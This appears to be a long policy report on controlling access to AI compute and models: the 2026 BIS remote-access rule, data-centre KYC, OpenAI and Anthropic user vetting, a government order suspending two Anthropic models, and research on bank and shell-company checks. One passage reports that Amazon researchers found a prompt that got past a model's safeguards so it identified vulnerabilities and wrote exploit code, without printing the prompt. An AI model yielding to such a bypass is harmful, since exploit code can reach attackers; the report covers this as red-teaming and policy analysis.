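Operators that were already renting out "significant" compute to covered companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough. BIS will consider applications case by case, with no stated presumption for or against approval. Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions".

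BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because it thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted there. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Chips sent to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, with an exception for approved entities.

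These measures also put pressure on host governments. The Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shortly before, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres in the country would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

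### When a data centre won't answer

The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, which would normally give the seller a reason not to ask. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot ignore obvious signs. But under BIS's *Know your customer guidance*, an exporter who has seen no red flag can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to verify it.

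BIS now requires an exporter supplying a data centre to obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks and to be able to produce it, according to a note to section 744.24 quoted in National Law Review. The checks have to cover whether persons from the covered countries own or control any of the data centre's customers, directly or indirectly. BIS wants to catch companies that restructure or spin off a subsidiary to hide a Chinese parent. While a bank checks who owns its own customers, a chip seller has to look at who owns its customer's customers, with which it has no dealings.

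A data centre also raises a red flag under the note if it declines or is unable to provide "information sufficient to verify compliance". The exporter is then presumed to have "knowledge" of the restricted use, unless it resolves the red flag before going ahead.

Law firms have described this passage differently. WilmerHale tells clients that the exporter is presumed to know of a violation. Holland & Knight also describes a presumption, but doesn't mention that the exporter can resolve the doubt first. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) tells exporters to resolve the red flag but leaves out the presumption. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes both and is closest to the passage's wording.

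WilmerHale's phrase "knowledge of a violation" also goes too far. If a data centre stays silent, the exporter is presumed to know that it rents more than 12 million TPP to covered companies. A sale that might have needed no licence then needs one, and the exporter breaks the law only by shipping without it.

A seller whose questions go unanswered can look for the facts elsewhere, such as in company registers or an outside audit, though BIS would have to accept that this settles the matter. It can also apply for a licence, but it would then have to describe to BIS a data centre it knows very little about. Many sellers will probably refuse to supply chips until the data centre answers, since the penalties for illegal exports can be large. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for unlicensed exports to China, twice the value of the goods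 and the most the law allows, according to BIS's *News and Updates*.

BIS's *Red Flag Indicators*, a general checklist for exporters, already included a buyer who doesn't want to explain what the goods are for. The bigger change is that being unable to answer now counts the same as refusing. A data centre may be unable to answer for innocent reasons. It may sell through resellers, it may own only the building while a tenant deals with the users, or its country's privacy law may forbid it to give customer records to a foreign company. BIS doesn't have to work out which explanation is true, or whether the operator is hiding something, because the seller's position is the same in every case.

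The same applies further down the chain. If an end user refuses to tell the reseller who owns it, the reseller cannot tell the data centre and the data centre cannot tell the seller, which can hold up the seller's shipment.

This pressure works only on a data centre that wants more chips, because otherwise no seller is asking it questions. A data centre that already has enough chips still needs a licence if it starts serving covered companies above the threshold, but BIS would have to discover that by other means. The presumption also doesn't cover a data centre that gives the seller a complete and plausible list of customers with false owners, because no missing answer would make the seller suspicious.

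It is also unclear what happens to an exporter who ships without an answer if the data centre turns out to have had no covered customers. It would be odd to say the exporter knew about customers that didn't exist. But the wording requires the exporter to resolve the red flag before proceeding, and few companies will want to risk shipping without doing so.

### Did the 2023 rule already forbid renting?

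BIS considers much of this renting to have been illegal already before November 2026. The 2023 restriction covers exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS now says this has always included chips for a foreign data centre if a Chinese company bought them indirectly or remotely used more than half of the data centre's compute. It advises companies that have broken the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

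The two tests cover different data centres. If a Chinese company rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data centre, it uses about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold but more than half of the data centre's total, so the 2023 rule applies. If it rents 1,000 H100s from an operator with 100,000, it uses 1% of the operator's total but nearly 16 million TPP, so the new rule applies.

Morrison Foerster reasonably call BIS's account of the older deals contestable. A company that read the earlier advice on computing services, and then the 2025 statement treating some rentals as a warning sign, is unlikely to have concluded that it needed a licence for every other rental. BIS can answer that the advice covered providing the service, while the 2023 rule covers shipping the chips. That distinction may hold up in court, but it would have helped data centres more if BIS had explained it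 before they signed their contracts.

### Does BIS have the power?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) authority over the movement of goods, software and technology. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that this authority covers a foreign company selling computing time to another foreign company. It also notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought it needed a new law.

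That bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items through the internet or the cloud, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. If it is still not law when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

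Most of the rule avoids the problem because the licence is for shipping a chip, and export law has long made shipments depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. A change of use at the Norwegian data centre is harder to fit into export law, though BIS can at least call the change a transfer.

The 90-day clause is the weakest part. An operator that rented chips to a Chinese company in October and still rents them out in December has not moved any chips or changed what it does with them, and WilmerHale point out that BIS does not identify the prohibition that a licence would lift. BIS may not need to win that argument, because it can also notify a company individually that specified shipments require a licence. An operator that wants more chips next year therefore has good reason to comply, whatever a court might eventually decide about the ones it already has.

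BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. WilmerHale take this as a sign that the agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

### Chips sold to China on condition of customer checks

Ten months earlier, BIS had loosened the restrictions on selling chips to China itself. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews applications to export Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. It had previously presumed that it would refuse them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to American customers. The exporter must also show that the sales won't take manufacturing capacity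 away from American buyers.

The text in the Federal Register also requires the Chinese recipient to run "rigorous" KYC procedures that keep unauthorised parties, such as organisations on US restricted lists, from using the chips remotely. Applicants must list remote users from certain countries. BIS is thus relying on a company in China to turn away customers, some of which may be Chinese organisations with official backing. The recipient has a reason to comply if it wants another licence, but less reason to look closely at a customer its own government would like it to serve.

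### The effect on Chinese developers

The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on Chinese AI. It does not by itself cut Chinese developers off from American chips in overseas data centres. Their suppliers can apply for licences, and a developer could rent fewer than 758 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, although training across scattered small clusters is slower. Chinese developers' future access will depend largely on how many licences BIS grants before 17 February and how many data centres stop serving Chinese customers to avoid the paperwork.

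## How do AI developers decide who may use their models?

A company that cannot get chips may still be able to use a finished model if the developer allows it. OpenAI and Anthropic check users with help from other companies. Persona, an identity-checking firm in San Francisco, examines documents for both, and cloud companies such as Amazon resell some of their models.

In 2026 the two developers gave access at roughly four levels:

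| Level | What the user has to show | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open use | Ordinary account details | The developer, automatically | A free Claude account |
| Verified account | A government ID, sometimes with a selfie, or business records | The developer, with Persona's help | OpenAI's verified organisations |
| Vetted organisation | Business records and a description of its security work | The developer | OpenAI's Daybreak Red |
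| Government-approved customer | No published requirements | The developer, after talks with US officials | The first users of GPT-5.6 |

### OpenAI's checks on organisations

In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations that use its API, the interface that connects other companies' software to its models. Organisations that passed could use more advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*. To pass, an organisation needed one person with a government ID from a country where OpenAI offers the API.

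OpenAI now has two checks, and a customer may need to pass one or both, according to its *API Organization Verification*. For the business check, the customer gives its legal name, address and, if asked, its tax or registration number, and describes what it does or how it plans to use the models. OpenAI may compare this information with official records and screen the customer for risk. OpenAI doesn't list beneficial owners among the details a customer should be ready to provide, although a bank would ask for them.

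For OpenAI's identity check, one person photographs an original passport, driving licence or similar ID, and may also have to take a selfie. OpenAI doesn't accept scans, photocopies or IDs stored on a phone. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for one employee to verify several shell companies.

OpenAI's check covers the organisation, not each of its users, as the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025). OpenAI may therefore know the identity of only one person at a company where 500 people use its models, and of none of that company's customers.

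A customer that fails OpenAI's identity check keeps whatever access it already had. OpenAI won't give further details of the decision and says its staff cannot override the result. Customers can retry or appeal only if the notice they receive offers it. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a solo developer describes failing because a Taiwanese identity card was in Chinese and the account name was in English. The developer changed the account name to match the English name on a passport, but the system would not allow a second attempt. This is only one user's report, but this kind of mistake affects honest foreigners more than Americans.

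OpenAI handles age checks separately, since they only have to establish whether a user is an adult.

### Anthropic's checks on individuals

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask for identification when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine account checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. It does not name the capabilities. In The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, a spokesperson described the check more narrowly, as a way for a "small subset of users" whom Anthropic suspects of breaking its rules but has not banned to keep their accounts.

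The user photographs a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona's software turns the selfie into a template of the face and matches it against the ID. Persona holds the images, but Anthropic is legally the data controller, so it decides how Persona may use them and how long it may keep them. Anthropic's staff can view the records through Persona's system, for example when someone appeals.

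This arrangement keeps passport scans off Anthropic's computers, but users have to trust a second company. The Next Web reports that the chat service Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and dropped it after users objected. In a separate security incident, about 2,500 Persona files were accessible on a system authorised for US government use.

Anthropic is more forgiving of failed checks than OpenAI. A user gets several attempts, can try another document and can then ask Anthropic's staff to review the case. Even after a user passes, Anthropic may ban them for being under 18, opening the account in an unsupported country or repeatedly breaking its rules.

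Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but the share banned because of identity checks is unknown. The company received 398,000 appeals in the same period and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every nine appeals. Few banned users appealed, perhaps because many of the accounts were fraudulent and their owners opened new ones.

Anthropic added identity and age checks to its privacy policy, effective 8 July 2026, but only for consumer accounts (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*). The change did not apply to business plans or to the platform that software developers use.

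### Exclusion by country and by owner

Anthropic also refuses customers based on their location or ownership. Its terms had long barred use from certain regions, including China, but Chinese companies got around this through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the bar to companies controlled from those regions, wherever they operate. The main test in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) is whether companies headquartered in those regions own more than 50% of the customer, directly or indirectly.

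Anthropic would bar a Singapore software firm that is 60% owned by a Shanghai company, even if all the firm's staff and customers were in Singapore. Anthropic also seems to add holdings together. If five Chinese companies each owned 11% of the firm, their combined 55% would bar it, although a bank's 25% ownership test would identify none of them. A smaller stake can also bar a firm if it gives the owner control.

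No export rule required this policy. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their managers prefer. It also feared that these customers would train competing models on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the policy could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions in revenue and called it the first public move of its kind by a major American AI company.

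Anthropic did not explain in the announcement how it would find out who owns a customer. The rule is easy to apply to a well-known subsidiary of a Chinese technology group, but much harder to apply to a small company with an unfamiliar name or a customer that buys through a reseller.

### What vetted users get, and what they must show

Some work looks the same whether someone is defending a computer system or attacking it. A security team may need to write code that exploits a flaw to prove the flaw is real. OpenAI and Anthropic block much of this work by default and relax the block for users they have vetted.

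OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added levels for people willing to prove that they work in defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now also called Daybreak Access, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the procedure for companies.

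A company first fills in a form about itself and its planned use. Persona then emails the company's contact to verify the business, and OpenAI checks whether the company is suitable. If OpenAI approves the company, it assigns it to one or both of two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work inside the company. Daybreak Red is for more advanced work and needs a separate approval. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval. By default, a company using GPT-6 Cyber through the API can connect only from approved internet addresses.

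After a company is approved, one of its administrators has to switch on access for particular employees or projects, so the company controls which of its own staff get it. OpenAI suggests testing the set-up by asking the model to demonstrate a publicly known flaw on the user's own machine. With standard safeguards, the model may refuse to build the exploit and instead offer a tool that checks for the flaw.

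Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue. OpenAI considers their identity, their intended use, the risk and how much they could contribute to cybersecurity generally. Applicants also have to secure their accounts, and the eligibility checks include hardware security keys, which are physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* sets out the legal terms. The customer warrants that everything on its form is true and must report any material change. It may use the access only for authorised, defensive work by its own staff, and may not share or resell it without OpenAI's written consent. If someone misuses the customer's credentials, the customer must cover the resulting claims against OpenAI, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

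OpenAI's addendum lets it suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund, and gives the customer no right of appeal. A separate government tier covers work on an approved public mission, and contractors in that tier may not use their access for other business.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. According to Anthropic, applicants give details of their organisation and the person applying, describe their security work, and attest that they have the security controls for the tier they want. Independent researchers can get only the lower tier, Defense access. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse afterwards. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that approved customers must then assign the access to particular groups of their own users, which OpenAI also requires.

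OpenAI and Anthropic still decide who may use their models when they sell through a cloud company. A customer that uses OpenAI's cyber models through Amazon still needs OpenAI's approval. Customers who get Claude through Google or Microsoft link their cloud accounts to Anthropic before they apply. Customers who use Claude inside another company's product apply through that company, which adds another intermediary between Anthropic and the user.

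An applicant's identity is easier to check than its description of the work, as with cloud customers. The ban on resale and the duty to report changes also depend on the customer's honesty, at least until the developer notices unusual use of the model.

### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic had started that programme in April so that organisations responsible for critical software could fix flaws before attackers found them.

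Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompt, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, wrote code showing how to exploit it. The government acted after it learned of Amazon's report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard quotes the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model to any destination in the world "or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". In the letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He gave no reason for the order, though he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

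The requirement extended to "deemed exports". Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The order therefore covered, for example, a French engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the company noted that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

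That night Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not asked for this. In its first statement, Anthropic said only that it had to switch them off "to ensure compliance". On 30 June it explained that the order had taken effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

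An internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their nationality, since a German can connect from Texas. Anthropic had asked only a small share of its consumer users for ID, and it accepts driving licences, which usually don't state the holder's citizenship. Even a foreign passport would not have shown that a user was a foreign person under US export rules, because those rules exclude permanent residents. With business customers, Anthropic might know the company but not the nationality of each employee or of the people using the company's products.

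Anthropic could have asked users to tick a box saying that they were not foreign persons. That would have been quick, but anyone could lie, and Anthropic would have risked prosecution by relying on their answers. Collecting documents from every user would have been more reliable but would have taken far longer than one evening.

A gatekeeper can apply a permit quickly only if it already has the information the permit depends on. Anthropic already sorted customers by region and tried to sort them by ownership, so an order against customers in particular countries would have been easier to follow. It had not asked users for their nationality before, and until it knew, it had to treat every user as a possible foreigner. The Bureau of Industry and Security later took a similar approach to data centres that won't identify their customers.

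The first users to regain access were ones Anthropic could easily identify. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the order on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique, but had not built a nationality check. Anthropic says the classifier works in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about serious flaws in its safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

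Anthropic argued throughout that the order was disproportionate. In its tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government has not published a technical case against it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it does so under a law with clear and transparent procedures.

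After the shutdown, lawyers advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to establish users' nationality, for example in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Techzine suggested that Anthropic's new identity checks might be a way to bring the models back. Anthropic denied any connection, and the dates support the denial if PPC Land is right that the new policy came out on 8 June, four days before the order. The checks would not have been enough anyway, because the policy did not cover business accounts.

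### GPT-5.6 and the choice of its first users

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

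OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it gave the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI treated this as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. An executive order Donald Trump signed on 2 June had called for a system in which developers could choose to show the government new models up to 30 days before wider release.

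It is unclear who chose the 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI picked them and passed on the names. Axios' source called them government-approved, as does *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, which adds that OpenAI did not disclose their names. In a post that SmarterX quotes, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a preview period for safety testing was "not a bad idea", but objected to "the government picking the customers".

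The White House denied having any such role. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a source described this as a green light from the administration, and that an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Altman told CNBC of a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the weeks before the release, according to Fortune (2026).

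A company outside the group of 20 therefore had no published standard to meet, and it was unclear who, if anyone, could admit it. OpenAI has broad discretion in its own vetting, but applicants know what to submit and who will decide.

OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the model from people who needed it, including those who defend computer systems. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting American models would undercut the effort to stay ahead of China, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The article also cites two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. If so, a foreign customer whom OpenAI turned away could have found a comparable model elsewhere.

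Some of the people Axios interviewed wanted the government involved, but with clear rules. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said it was hard to build a business around "a moving target". Published tests would make it easier for developers and customers to plan, though Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, expects developers to try to game them.

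## What do banks and payment firms contribute, and how well has their own checking worked?

A start-up that rents 2,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour owes its cloud provider about $8.6 million. It will probably pay by bank transfer, which either its own bank or the provider's bank could refuse. The KYC checks that cloud companies might have to run are also modelled on those of banks, which researchers have tested for years with mostly discouraging results.

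### What a bank can see and stop

The start-up's bank sees the payment but not what it buys, so $2.9 million a month to Amazon could come from an AI developer or from a retailer with a busy website. The bank learns more from a payment to a firm that rents out only AI chips, especially if the customer is a new company with no obvious income. The bank can then ask to see the contract.

A lender learns much more. AI chips are expensive, so companies that rent them out often borrow to buy them, using the chips as security. The cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion this way in 2023. The borrower repays the loan with rent from its customers, so the lender wants to know where the chips will be and who will use them. The lender can also forbid the borrower to serve certain customers without a licence, and demand its money back if it does. But a data centre can avoid these questions by paying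 cash or borrowing from a less thorough lender.

People usually pay for small cloud accounts and model subscriptions by card. A card payment passes from the bank that issued the card, through a network such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that serves the seller. The issuing bank knows who the cardholder is, but the AI developer sees little more than the card details and the country of issue. The developer can easily reject cards from countries it doesn't serve, but a customer can get around this by borrowing a card or buying a prepaid one abroad.

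Card networks have more power over sellers than over buyers. If a reseller of forbidden model access loses its merchant account, it can no longer take card payments from anyone. But closing an honest developer's account to stop one of its customers would make no sense.

### What export officials ask of banks

US export rules apply to banks as well as to sellers. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from financing or servicing goods covered by the rules while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) explains that this applies to banks anywhere in the world, and that they are held to the same broad definition of knowledge as exporters. A bank would therefore risk breaking the law if it knowingly financed chips for a data centre that lacked the licence it needed under the November 2026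 rule.

BIS advises banks to check customers against its restricted lists when they open an account and regularly afterwards, and in some cases to check the customers' own customers. Banks should then review past payments for red flags, such as a customer that refuses to give details of end users or ownership, an address shared with a listed company, or a payment that the customer reroutes at the last minute away from a country of concern. If a bank can't resolve a red flag, BIS recommends that it stop dealing with the parties involved.

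BIS generally doesn't expect banks to look for these signs before a payment goes through. It recommends real-time screening only for cross-border payments that are likely to involve exports, and only by checking names the bank already has against certain lists. A chip smuggler who needs to make just one large payment may therefore be finished before the bank notices anything. Customers who rent chips have to keep paying, so a bank that becomes suspicious after the first month can still stop the second payment.

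Banks also have trouble finding out whether a deal is lawful. BIS won't confirm to a third party that a licence exists, so the bank has to ask its customer for a copy. The bank can track an application if it has the case number.

Banks also give information to the government. In June 2022 and May 2023, BIS and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime agency, issued joint alerts about exports to Russia. In November 2023 they extended the alerts to export-control evasion anywhere in the world and gave banks a code, "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT", to put in their suspicious-activity reports. BIS uses those reports in its investigations, and FinCEN named advanced semiconductors among the priorities.

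After a bank files a report, BIS may give it further information that establishes the bank's knowledge of a violation. The bank must then make sure it doesn't service the trade, and may have to drop the customer. This feedback from BIS may be the most useful part of the arrangement, because officials who have uncovered a front company can have its payments stopped even if the payments looked ordinary to the bank.

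The 2024 guidance deals with goods, software and technology, and has no advice on spotting payments for rented compute. Law firms still expect investigators to look more closely at the money behind AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* warns that recent BIS and Justice Department actions show the risk of enforcement extending to financial institutions and data centre operators.

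### Buying an anonymous company

Banks find it hardest to identify a customer's owner when the customer is a shell company, which has no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. Under FATF's standards, the agents who set up such companies are supposed to identify the owner. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether they do.

The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company and keep the arrangement confidential, and usually asked what identity documents the agent needed. If a reply didn't answer that question, the researchers asked again.

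They assigned different versions of the email at random. In the harmless version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In a second, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and advised on government purchasing. In a third, he was a citizen of a country such as Lebanon or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a combination that international guidance treats as a sign of possible terrorist financing. Because the assignment was random, any consistent difference in the replies should come from the email.

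Of the agents who replied, 22% asked for no identity document, and 48% did not ask for certified photo ID, which the researchers took as the international standard. Of all the harmless emails sent, 8.68% produced an offer of an anonymous company, so the researchers calculated that a customer sending that email would have to approach 11.5 agents, on average, to get one offer.

| International sample | Approaches needed per anonymous offer |
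|---|---|
| Harmless customer | 11.5 |
| Corruption risk | 11.3 |
| Terrorist-financing risk | 18.5 |
| Agents in rich countries | 7.8 |
| Agents in developing countries | 12 |
| Agents in tax havens | 25.2 |

Agents were a little more careful with the apparent terrorist than with the Norwegian, but they offered anonymous companies to the apparently corrupt official as readily as to anyone else. They apparently worried more about an enforcer they already knew than about international rules. Telling them about the rules made no clear difference, but in the United States, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, cut the share of emails that brought an anonymous offer from 11.1% to 7.6%.

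About half the agents in the international sample and 77% in a separate American sample never replied. Over 90% of these silent agents also ignored an innocuous question about whether they were still in business, so most probably weren't screening out suspicious customers. The researchers didn't buy any companies in this study, so a few of the agents who replied with offers might still have asked for a passport before completing the sale.

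The poor American results are weaker evidence of failed checks than they seem, because the United States did not license or regulate these agents. Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas did much better, and none of the agents the researchers contacted there offered an anonymous company. Findley and colleagues conclude that regulating agents works where governments actually do it. That is encouraging for compute checks, though they would need licensing and regular audits as well as a rule.

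A repeat in 2020–21 was less encouraging. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of emails leading to an anonymous offer rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share meeting the full standard fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The list of agents had changed, so the apparent decline may not be real. But governments had tightened their ownership rules in the meantime, and several had set up public registers of owners. These registers recorded whatever companies declared, including a British entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, and the repeat showed no sign of improvement.

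### Asking banks for an account

Banks have larger compliance departments than company agents and face larger fines, so they might be expected to check customers better. To test this, the same researchers, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, set up a dozen companies and sent more than 15,000 emails to 5,000 internationally connected banks (*Replication Data for*). They varied each company's country, and with it the apparent risk of corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, as well as the income the company claimed.

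Under international rules, banks should examine risky customers more closely. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that a company's risk had only a small effect on how often banks offered it an account and whether they properly identified its owner. Banks were no more interested in a company with $30 million in revenue than in one with $500,000, which does not fit well with the idea that they knowingly take dirty money when it pays enough.

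ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that about a third of the replies from banks that asked for identification did not specify that the documents had to be the real owner's. An employee or a hired representative could have sent a passport instead.

Most banks never answered. A conference version of the study, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, put the response rate at 22.7%. As with the agents, caution probably doesn't explain the silence, since about 75% of banks had also ignored a harmless test message. The experiment covers only first contact by email, not how banks monitor accounts once they are open.

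Findley and colleagues think bank staff follow a routine when they open accounts, completing a form in much the same way for everyone. The researchers note that David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, complained in 2019 that checking often became "just a tick-box process".

The 2024 Commerce draft, which would let cloud companies design their own checks according to risk, could easily end up the same way. A provider with thousands of applicants would need a standard form, and its staff would have little time to consider unusual applicants. Egan and Heim's plan is less likely to have this problem, since a provider with only a few very large customers could investigate each one.

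### How much criminal money do the checks catch?

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), the best-known attempt to add up the results, estimates that the whole system takes less than 0.1% of criminal money from criminals. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind this estimate. Authorities recover about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or over $100 for each dollar recovered.

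Nobody can measure criminal income directly, so the $3 trillion is a rough guess. Pol admits that the data are poor and the findings can't be definitive. Other estimates of the share of their money that criminals lose are similarly low, though. The United Nations put it at 0.2% in 2011, according to interest.co.nz, and Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) give a range of 0.1% to 1.1%.

A more serious criticism is that Pol measures the wrong thing, because checks that intercept little criminal money may still be worth having if they deter crime. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that checks force criminals into expensive detours, which act as a tax on crime. Fracassi and colleagues likewise note that the interception figures leave out deterrence.

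Deterrence could justify the cost of the checks even if the authorities never seized a dollar. Compliance costs of $300 billion are a tenth of Pol's $3 trillion figure for criminal income. If that income would be a tenth higher without the checks, the crime they prevent would be worth roughly what they cost. But an effect of that size would have to be shown, and after a research conference on the subject, the Central Bank of The Bahamas (2020) reported that none of the papers or discussions had produced persuasive evidence that the rules reduce the underlying crime.

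Part of the difficulty is that governments haven't settled what the rules are for. When Ferwerda (2018) asked European officials about the goal, their answers ranged from reducing crime and confiscating assets to simply complying with FATF's recommendations, which a bank can do fully without stopping any criminals.

Compute rules should be easier to judge, because they target a few large customers or particular companies. A system that caught every large customer might be a success even if it missed 99% of small ones, but missing a single dangerous training run might make it a failure, however many harmless customers it identified.

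### A bank that did not look

Banks sometimes miss suspicious activity because they don't monitor the transactions at all. In October 2024 TD Bank, one of the ten largest banks in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering programme. It agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the US Justice Department, the bank's automatic monitoring left out 92% of transactions by volume between January 2018 and April 2024, worth about $18.3 trillion.

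Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. The leader of one network gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards in return for help. Staff had noticed some of the suspicious activity, but managers had kept the compliance budget flat while the bank grew.

TD Bank had written policies, trained staff and government supervisors, yet gaps in its monitoring lasted for years. Cloud companies under a know-your-customer (KYC) rule would have the same incentive to spend less on work that brings in no revenue. TD Bank's record suggests that a regulator should test what a programme monitors rather than rely on yearly certificates like those in the Commerce Department's draft rule.

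### When cutting off payments worked

The best evidence in favour of using payment firms comes from research on spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) asked which part of the spam business would be hardest for the sellers to replace. They collected three months of spam containing nearly a billion web addresses, traced the websites and their hosts, and made more than 100 purchases of drugs, replica watches and software. They then used the card statements to identify the banks that had handled the money.

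The sellers used huge numbers of web addresses and could replace a blocked one quickly and cheaply, but only three banks provided payment services for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A seller that loses its bank has to persuade another one to accept it, which can take days or weeks and costs far more than a new web address.

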